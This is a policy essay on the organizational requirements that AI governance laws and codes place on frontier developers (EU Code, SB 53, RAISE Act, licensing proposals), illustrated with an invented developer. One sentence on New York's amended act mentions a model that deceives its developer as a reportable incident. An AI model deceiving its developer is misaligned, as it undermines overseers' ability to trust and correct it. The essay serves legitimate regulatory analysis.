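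A signatory must define responsibilities clearly at all levels of the organization. It is presumed to have done so if it adopts all four arrangements, as appropriate for its risks. The arrangements are optional, so a company with an unusual structure can try to show that it meets the duty in another way. This combination of a principle and optional rules would suit a licensing authority well, because most applicants would probably adopt the four arrangements and inspectors could spend their time on the applicants that didn't.

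None of the four roles includes the power to stop a release. The chief risk officer can assess a model and object to it, but Commitment 8 does not require anyone to wait for the officer's agreement. The company must "confirm" its safety framework before the model goes on the market, which means getting whatever approvals its own governance procedures require. Those procedures could give the final decision to the head of product. A licensing law that borrowed Commitment 8 would also need to specify who can delay a launch.

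The duty on resources covers staff, money, access to information and computing power. Including computing power is useful because a safety team that has to wait behind the product team for chips may be unable to rerun a test within four days. But the Code gives no amounts. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so someone still has to decide whether, say, ten risk specialists are enough.

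### Seven indicators of a healthy risk culture

The Code requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and gives these examples of what would indicate one:

1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.
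4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports appropriately.
6. The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
7. The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities work-related information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it.

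The licensing proposals contain nothing as specific about culture as the Code. Under the Code's fourth indicator, a relevant employee survey has to ask whether employees feel able to object. This would have prevented a doubtful score in the assessment of xAI's safety framework, which earned credit for surveying employees about the future of AI.

However, these are only examples, and the Code joins them with "and/or", so a signatory could miss several and still argue that its culture is healthy. The Code also sets no threshold, so it is unclear what should happen if 40% of staff are not comfortable raising concerns.

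Some of these indicators would also be better evidence for a licence than others. An inspector can check the annual notice in an afternoon and compare the terms of a safety manager's bonus with the third indicator. The survey is more informative but easier to distort once a licence is at stake, and reporting channels are ambiguous in the same way as incident logs. An authority could make the notice and the ban on retaliation strict licence conditions, and use the survey and the reports to decide whom to interview.

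Another provision depends on a judgment of the company's character. Developers must normally give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a full report on a model by the time they release it. They may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, but only if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith. This small privilege resembles the "fit and proper" test in British finance, because a regulator's opinion of the company affects when it can comfortably launch. The provision does not list what counts as good faith, so a developer could make the same complaint critics made about "reputation" in the Center for AI Policy's draft.

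### The law behind the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and reports that Meta declined. The AI Act still binds Meta, which must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that hasn't signed compare its measures with the Code's, and warn that it may receive more requests for information. Meta therefore doesn't need a risk committee, but it may have to explain how it complies without one. Even for signatories, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

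The Commission's enforcement powers apply from August 2026, a year after signatories were first expected to comply. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Although providers need no licence, the Commission can also ask them under Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and those that refuse risk a fine.

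The Commission would find it harder to act over bad management alone. Commitment 8 rests on Article 55(1), which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention committees or culture. The Commission would have to argue that the company's poor organization made its risk mitigation inadequate. An oversight body under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would face much the same difficulty, but the Commission could at least point to a published standard that the company had signed.

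The AI Office would have reasonable documents to work from. Signatories must give it an unredacted copy of their safety framework, including how they allocate responsibility for risk. They must reassess the framework at least once a year after a model's release, record any departures from it with the reasons, and plan remedies where the causes could recur. The AI Office can also ask for their key risk management decisions. This is roughly the documentary part of what Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine at their second assurance level, though Commitment 8 does not provide for interviews.

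The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code doubted that the AI Office had enough people. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties, so the unit would have about 7 to 20 people per provider, enough to learn how a company works. But they asked for exceptional technical talent, not people experienced in inspecting companies.

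### California's duty to describe and its duty to protect

California's SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework that describes their approach to ten matters, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

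That item does not require a risk committee, a safety officer or a vote. A developer could write in its framework that the chief executive alone decides on every release after reading a two-page memo, and it would be following that framework as long as the chief executive read the memo before deciding.

The duty goes further than disclosure because the developer has to keep its promises. If its framework requires a committee to vote on each release and the developer skips a vote, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could abolish the committee and explain why afterwards, whereas a British nuclear licensee must show that a reorganization is safe before carrying it out.

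SB 53's whistleblower rules are much firmer. No frontier developer may retaliate against a covered employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. Nor may a contract forbid such a report. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, with these features:

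- The employee receives a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done.
- Officers and directors see the reports and the responses at least once a quarter.
- If a report accuses an officer or director, that person is left out of the quarterly briefing.

If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Courts can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the dismissal might discourage other employees. These rules would add substantially to the 2023 licensing framework, whose incident reporting programme included no protection for the employees who have to make the reports.

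However, they might not cover the engineer with the power-grid finding. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the testing team probably qualifies, but one who noticed the problem during other work may not. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list includes expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but advice to a human hacker seems to fit neither category.

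The engineer might still be protected for reporting a breach of the law, for example if the company had promised in its framework to retest the model and did not. Kodama and Chen note that this protection extends to all employees based in California. The EU Code covers this case better because it names offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that signatories must manage. A legislature that turned SB 53's reporting channel into a licence condition should widen the list of dangers that employees can report.

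### What New York removed and what it added

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

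The original RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. It also required developers to report the critical failure of a technical or administrative control as a safety incident if the failure clearly increased the risk of critical harm. A company that released a model after its internal approval process broke down might have had to tell the state, even if nobody was hurt. The act also banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

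The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains none of this. Its clause on internal governance repeats California's, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the matter. An incident is now reportable only if it involves actual harm or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases catastrophic risk. The amended text has no whistleblower clause, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million.

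Hochul's complaint about specificity makes sense for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but the duty to put senior people in charge of compliance was one of the most specific in the act. An inspector could have checked it by asking for their names. The amended act instead requires three contact people, whose stated responsibility is to receive government inquiries.

The contacts appear in a new disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must give the company's names and addresses and, if the company is privately held, list everyone who owns at least 5% or has done so in the previous five years. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the act does not provide for rejecting a complete statement over unsuitable owners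 or weak management.

The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A full year of penalties would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

Still, the statement could be useful in a licensing law. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023 did not require companies to register their owners, although Gary Marcus warned at the Senate hearing that a change of ownership can undo a company's good values. New York requires a developer to renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. A licensing authority could reassess the company's governance at the same times.

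The office that will run the scheme is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so its staff should have colleagues who know how to assess a company's management. The office may write rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably ask every developer to report who has the power to delay a release, but it would have a weaker legal basis for ordering a developer to give someone that power.

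### Audits in Illinois and approved auditors in Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo independent audits. An auditor can find that a company's risk committee never meets, which California's attorney general might not discover from a published framework. For the audit duty to serve as a licence condition, however, the law would have to set a standard for the company to meet and a minimum depth for the audit, such as one of the AI Assurance Levels.

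The Great American AI Act, a 2026 federal draft with a successor bill in July, would have the government approve auditors rather than developers. Its organizational criteria therefore apply to the auditors, who should be competent and independent of the companies they examine.

Under the EU Code's wording, an independent outsider has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An auditor with forty clients could easily pass this independence test, but one that gets half its income from a single developer probably should not, even if it is fully qualified. This problem could be common because there are so few frontier developers.

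Approving auditors helps prepare for a licence by creating a group of people whom an authority can trust to inspect companies. But Congress would still have to make permission to release a model depend on a satisfactory audit, as the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2025. It would also have to tell the auditors to examine the company as well as its models.

### The Senate talks and the White House accord

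The Senate measure under negotiation in September 2026 would have come closer to a licence. According to Reuters, it would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of certain models deemed unsafe, though the extent of this power was still under discussion. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks.

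A duty of care could let a court examine the company itself. If a model caused a disaster, a judge might ask whether a careful developer would have let the head of sales overrule the safety team. The EU Code could help show what careful developers do. As reported, the power to block concerned unsafe models, so it would not cover a badly run company whose latest model passed its tests.

The measure would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, such as the use of a model to design a biological weapon. California requires developers to describe their internal governance for managing such risks. Depending on the final wording, the United States could gain a federal power to block models and lose some of its few legal duties about how developers are run. Congress could keep those duties by copying the state provisions into the federal law.

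The talks had stalled by 29 September, as Everett and Gold reported, and as of December there is no report of an agreement.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The controls, auditor and committee all concern the company itself and overlap with the Code's roles of oversight and assurance.

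The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A signatory that dissolved its board committee would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. California could penalize the company if it had written the committee into its published safety framework, because SB 53 would then require it to do what it had promised. The accord may also matter in a later debate on licensing, since companies that have agreed to an external auditor and a board committee will find it harder to argue that such requirements are unworkable.

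### Which clauses could become licence conditions

Only some of the clauses could serve as licence conditions as written. To do so, a clause must be clear about what an applicant needs to have, and an authority must be able to check this before granting permission.

| Clause | What the developer must do | Usable as a licence condition? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: monitoring executive outside research and product development | Have one, or show another clear division of responsibility | Yes |
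| EU Code: board committee or independent body for oversight | Have one, or show another clear division of responsibility | Yes |
| EU Code: appropriate resources | Provide them | Only with a way to decide how much is enough |
| EU Code: healthy risk culture | Promote it | In part, such as the ban on retaliation |
| SB 53: anonymous reporting channel | Have one | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE: internal governance | Describe it and follow the description | No, because any honest description will do |
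| RAISE: disclosure statement | File it | No, because it is a registration |
| RAISE as first passed, now repealed: senior personnel responsible for compliance | Designate them | Yes |
| SB 315: independent audit | Have its practices checked | Only with a standard to pass |
| White House accord: controls, auditor and board committee | Keep a voluntary promise | Only after a legislature writes it into law |

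The four clauses marked "yes" could be added to the licensing proposals with little rewriting. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework requires a risk management programme but does not specify what it must contain, and the two clauses from the EU Code would supply some of that detail. California's reporting channel would add detail to the framework's incident reporting programme. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 act requires auditors to certify that a developer's safeguards are sufficient, and Congress could define safeguards to include all four clauses.

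The clauses that failed the test could still supply evidence. Judges scoring an applicant's "willingness" under the Center's 2024 draft could ask whether managers' incentives discourage excessive risk-taking and whether the company acts on internal reports, which are the third and fifth indicators in the Code. They could also compare the company's conduct with the promises in any framework it published under SB 53.

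Even together, these clauses would not guarantee that anyone can stop a release. A legislature would have to add that power, for example through the rule suggested earlier, under which a written objection from the head of the risk team delays the release until a vote.

Some clauses would also work less well if a licence depended on them. A developer that describes its governance under SB 53 loses little by admitting that its safety team is small or that one executive makes most of the decisions. If it could lose a licence because of the same description, it would write the description to satisfy the inspector.

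## One applicant assessed under each proposal

Tarnfield is an invented AI developer with 800 employees that wants to release a new frontier model. The model passes every capability test, and the company's written safety plans are complete. Four other facts are less reassuring:

- The head of safety reports to the head of product.
- Before the release of the previous model, two safety researchers objected in writing. One wrote that the company had cut its hacking tests from ten days to three, and the other that nobody had tested the model with the tools customers would connect to it. The head of product overruled both without giving reasons.
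- Criminals later got around that model's safeguards and used it to break into a hospital network. Tarnfield's own incident plan allowed 15 days to report this to the authority, but the company took 55.
- The safety staff fell from 60 people to 30 in a year.

These facts suggest that Tarnfield might not carry out its excellent plans. They don't prove that the new model is dangerous. The two researchers may have been wrong, and software may now do some of the work of the 30 people who left. The assessments assume that each proposal became law two years ago exactly as worded, and that the authority has not yet written any rules of its own.

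### The reporting line

Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023, Tarnfield would register information about its models, which would not normally include an organization chart. The oversight body would learn who the head of risk management reports to only if it chose to audit the company and asked. It could then argue that a risk management programme is inadequate if its head works for the person whose product the programme may delay. Tarnfield would reply that it maintains a programme, which is all that the text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal requires. The body would therefore have trouble refusing a licence on this ground.

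Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, the judges would be more likely to discover that Tarnfield's warnings go through the head of product. According to Mowshowitz, an applicant for a training permit submits a plan for who receives which information during training and a plan for handling unexpected capabilities, which includes reporting the anomaly to the government. If Tarnfield's plans are honest, they would show the role of the head of product. The judges could then score Tarnfield low on willingness to carry out a halt, but whether it was denied the permit for this would depend on weights that the agency had not yet chosen.

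A regulator applying the minimum standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose could not deny Tarnfield a deployment licence over its reporting line, because their proposal lists internal governance among additional practices rather than minimum standards. Under Altman's 2023 proposal, the agency would have no reason to ask about the reporting line.

### The overruled objections

Both objections are in writing, so anyone entitled to see the company's records could find them. The 2023 framework lets the oversight body audit a company seeking a licence, which presumably includes access to its records, although the framework does not specify which ones. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that regulators may need powers to request information for an investigation, inspect sites and require audits. They discuss these powers for an authority that penalizes breaches, but a licensing authority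 would need them just as much.

The content of the researchers' complaint would matter under Anderljung and colleagues' standards, which require a developer to assess risks thoroughly. Three days of hacking tests may not be thorough, so the authority could conclude that Tarnfield broke this standard with its previous model and withdraw that model's licence. The new model would still qualify if its own assessment was sound. If the researchers had objected only that sales managers were running the release meetings, no minimum standard would have covered their complaint.

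Under the 2024 draft, either researcher could take the matter to the agency, since the Center for AI Policy included protection for people who report "concerns or violations". The judges could then treat the unexplained decisions as evidence about willingness. With no reasons on file, they would have to guess whether a decision was sensible or reckless, or interview the head of product. The objections might lower the score considerably, but again the text does not establish whether they would determine the outcome.

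Altman wanted independent experts to determine whether a model meets safety standards. The experts might read the second objection and test the new model with customers' tools. If the model passed, the objection would have no further effect.

### The late incident report

The authority already has Tarnfield's report, but it would notice the delay only if the report gave the date of discovery. The 2023 framework sets no deadline, and Mowshowitz mentions none in the 2024 draft, so the report is 40 days late only under Tarnfield's own plan.

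Under the 2023 framework, the late report could damage the application more than any other fact. Incident reporting is one of the four programmes on which the licence depends, and "maintaining" a programme arguably means keeping it in working order. On that reading, the oversight body could refuse the licence. But the text equally supports treating one late report in two years as an isolated lapse. The framework also suggests giving enforcement powers to state attorneys general as well as the oversight body. They might sue over the harm to the hospital, though their case would concern the break-in more than the delay in reporting it.

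In the wording that Mowshowitz quotes from the 2024 draft, judges score an applicant's willingness to carry out the plans "described in subsections (g) through (j)", but the plan for reporting incidents comes under subsection (f). Under a literal reading, the judges would give Tarnfield full marks for its well-written incident plan and could not count its failure to follow that plan as unwillingness. They could get around this by inferring that a company that ignores one plan will probably ignore the others, such as the plan to monitor and shut down a deployed model. Adding (f) to the list would close the gap.

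Anderljung and colleagues include incident reporting pathways among the prudent practices for monitoring a released model. They also suggest that companies could be required to report accidents above a certain severity. If the standards set a reporting deadline, Tarnfield's delay would clearly breach it, and the company could lose its licence. Altman's licensing plan does not include incident reporting. The agency he proposes might act if the break-in showed that the old model had failed a standard, regardless of how promptly Tarnfield reported the incident.

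### The loss of half the safety staff

The 2024 draft covers this fact most directly, because judges score the applicant's "resources" and "abilities". The judges would need staff numbers for at least two dates, since a list of 30 safety specialists looks respectable by itself. They could then ask whether 30 people can carry out plans that the company wrote when it had 60. But a judge who took "resources" to mean money would give a rich company like Tarnfield a high score.

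The 2023 framework does not mention staffing, but an auditor could treat the cut as a sign of weak risk management. Anderljung and colleagues want outside auditors and red teams to have enough resources, but set no similar requirement for the developer's own safety staff. Under their standards, the cut would matter only once it had an effect, such as a missed risk assessment. Altman's agency could consider the cut only if the people who left included security specialists, because he wrote that licensees might have to adopt state-of-the-art security.

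### What the texts settle

Tarnfield would get a licence under Altman's proposal. It would also get one for its new model under Anderljung and colleagues' minimum standards, but it could lose the licence for its previous model. Under the 2023 framework, only the late report would give the oversight body a reasonable case for refusal. All four facts could count under the 2024 draft, but the result would depend on the scoring rules.

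A future authority would therefore have a lot to decide. Under the framework, it would have to decide how poor a programme can be before it no longer counts as one. Under the draft, it would have to set the weights and any minimum scores. Anderljung and colleagues leave the content of the standards to a process involving experts and the public, which could include or omit a rule on independent safety staff. Altman's agency would mainly have to choose tests and pass marks, and Tarnfield's reporting line would not affect the decision whichever tests it chose.

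The table applies the five questions only to organizational criteria. An entry is "specific" if the text answers the question, "delegated" if it leaves the answer to a later body, and "silent" if it does neither.

| Proposal | Does it name an organizational matter? | What must the developer have? | What evidence counts? | Who judges? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 framework | **Specific:** four programmes, including "risk management" | **Silent:** "maintaining" the programmes, with no standard | **Silent:** power to "conduct audits", with no list of evidence | **Specific:** "independent oversight body" | **Specific:** licence "conditioned on" the programmes |
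| 2024 draft | **Specific:** section 8(f), "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" | **Delegated:** section 8(e), scoring rules from the agency | **Delegated:** section 8(e), audits and other checks the agency may require | **Specific:** three "AI Judges" | **Specific:** refusal, conditions or a request for revisions |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | **Specific:** "risk and safety incident registers", as an example | **Delegated:** "a specified set of safety standards" | **Delegated:** possible powers to request information and inspect sites | **Delegated:** a footnote leaves the choice of agency open | **Specific:** licence "granted and sustained" only with compliance |
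| Altman, 2023 | **Specific:** risk assessment and security, in his written answers | **Delegated:** "state-of-the-art" security, for the agency to interpret | **Silent:** experts report on whether "the model" complies | **Specific:** a new agency | **Specific:** the agency can take the licence away |

Readers could reasonably dispute several of these marks. Although the 2023 framework's answer could be called specific because it lists four things a developer must have, Tarnfield could not learn from the list whether it needs to move its head of safety, and no clause requires the oversight body to work this out. The framework's answer on failure is specific only for a company with no programme. For a company with a poor one, "silent" would be a fairer mark.

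The 2024 draft requires plans as evidence, but a plan can't show whether the company would follow it. The agency therefore has to choose what evidence to use in judging the company's willingness. The draft specifies what judges may do with a failed application, but it leaves the agency to decide whether a weak organization is enough reason to fail one.

Anderljung and colleagues say a development licence "could, for example" require the incident registers. A reader interested only in deployment licences would probably mark their proposal as silent on this point. Altman's proposal is also hard to classify, because the three-point plan he gave Senator Kennedy covers only models. His written answers add risk assessment and security, but he did not expressly ask the agency to define "state-of-the-art".

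Even with these doubts, no proposal gets "specific" for what the developer must have or what evidence counts. Tarnfield's lawyers would know where to send the application and what the company could lose, but not what it needs to change.

### A redrafted condition

The requirement to maintain a risk management programme could become a licence condition like the following. The numbers are illustrative.

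1. **Matter.** The developer must keep its assessment of severe risks independent of the people who would gain from a release.
2. **Required arrangements.**
   - The head of risk reports to the chief executive or the board, and not to anyone who runs research or products.
   - A named manager answers every written safety objection, with reasons, before the release. If the head of risk objects, the release waits for a board vote.
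   - The developer reports a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it.
   - Before cutting its safety staff by more than 20% in 12 months, the board records why the remaining staff can carry out the safety plans.
3. **Evidence.** The applicant supplies its organization chart and 24 months of objections, incident records and monthly staff numbers. Inspectors interview ten employees in private. They choose whom to interview and include anyone who objected in writing.
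4. **Judge.** Two inspectors from the oversight body decide. If they disagree, a third inspector makes the decision.
5. **Failure.** If an arrangement is missing, the body refuses the licence until it exists. After a single breach of an existing arrangement, the body grants the licence but inspects the company before its next release. After two or more breaches within 24 months, or if the applicant falsifies records, the body refuses or withdraws the licence for at least six months.

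The reporting line borrows from the EU Code, and the rule on staff cuts resembles the control of reorganizations at British nuclear sites.

If this condition had been in force for the past two years, Tarnfield would not get its licence until it changed its reporting line. The two unanswered objections, the late report and the unrecorded staff decision would also count as four breaches, so it would have to wait at least six months. Its perfect test results would not change the decision. However, the company would know exactly what it had done wrong and could challenge any of the findings in court.

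### The cost of paper compliance

Tarnfield could meet much of the condition without becoming safer. It could redraw the organization chart so that the head of safety reports to the chief executive, while the head of product still controls the safety budget. Managers could answer each objection with "risk considered and accepted", or ask researchers to raise concerns by phone, which would leave the objection log empty. If the company needed more safety staff, it could give 15 product testers safety job titles.

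Schuett and colleagues warn that detailed rules encourage this kind of box-ticking. The private interviews are the main protection against it. Two researchers who used to object in writing could explain why they stopped if they trust the inspectors to keep their names confidential, but confidentiality is difficult when only two people have ever objected.

A company could also avoid the 20% rule by making smaller cuts each year. If it cut its safety staff by 19% a year, it would keep 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81 = 53% after three years, going from 60 people to 32 without a board record. A second limit on cuts over three years would fix this, but it would add another rule.

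### The cost of inspection

If the interviews, records and written decision take 30 inspector-days per applicant, assessing ten frontier developers once a year would take 300 days, or between one and two full-time inspectors working 220 days a year each. That effort is small compared with the possible harm. But the 2023 framework also covers companies that sell facial recognition and other high-risk systems. If it applied to 500 companies, the same work would take 15,000 days and about 68 inspectors. A detailed condition is therefore much easier to justify when the licensing threshold covers few companies.

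Even a few inspectors may be hard to find. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, recommends independent assurance of developers' general safety practices as well as specific systems, but notes that an independent private market for it does not yet exist. The 2024 draft would at least help a public agency compete for staff. It would allow faster hiring and, for many posts, pay at 150% of the normal base rate, according to Mowshowitz. It would also charge application fees, though it sets no amounts and Mowshowitz objects to any substantial fee.

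Inspection also creates a security risk, because Tarnfield's objection log might describe in detail how to misuse a model. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators collect only clearly necessary information and limit the number of officials who see it. Inspectors could read the log at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions, but then an appeal board or court would have less to review.

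### The cost to judgement

A precise condition can give the wrong result in a particular case. Suppose Tarnfield discovers a flaw that lets attackers take over its current model, and wants to release a corrected version tonight. The head of risk objects because nobody has tested the correction properly. Under the condition, the release must wait for the board, even if waiting is more dangerous than releasing the correction. The drafters could add an exception for urgent repairs, but then managers would have a reason to call an ordinary release urgent.

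Inspectors also could no longer excuse harmless breaches. If Tarnfield's objectors were plainly mistaken and its late report concerned an incident everyone already knew about, a sensible inspector might want to grant the licence with a warning, but the condition would still require a refusal. Letting inspectors waive breaches would solve this, but it would revive the concern about favouritism that made Mowshowitz uncomfortable with the 2024 draft.

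The opposite mistake, licensing a company that should be refused, is more worrying. A company could have the required reporting line, answer every objection and report on time, while its chief executive quietly denies promotion to anyone who objects. If inspectors could consider only the listed arrangements, they would have to approve it. To catch such a company without adding many more rules, a legislature would need to let inspectors use some judgement.

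One compromise is to attach a limited consequence to the first item, which states the general principle. If inspectors found that the company met every listed requirement but still punished objectors, they could not refuse the licence for that reason alone. They could require an inspector to attend its release meetings for the next year, giving written reasons so that the company could appeal.
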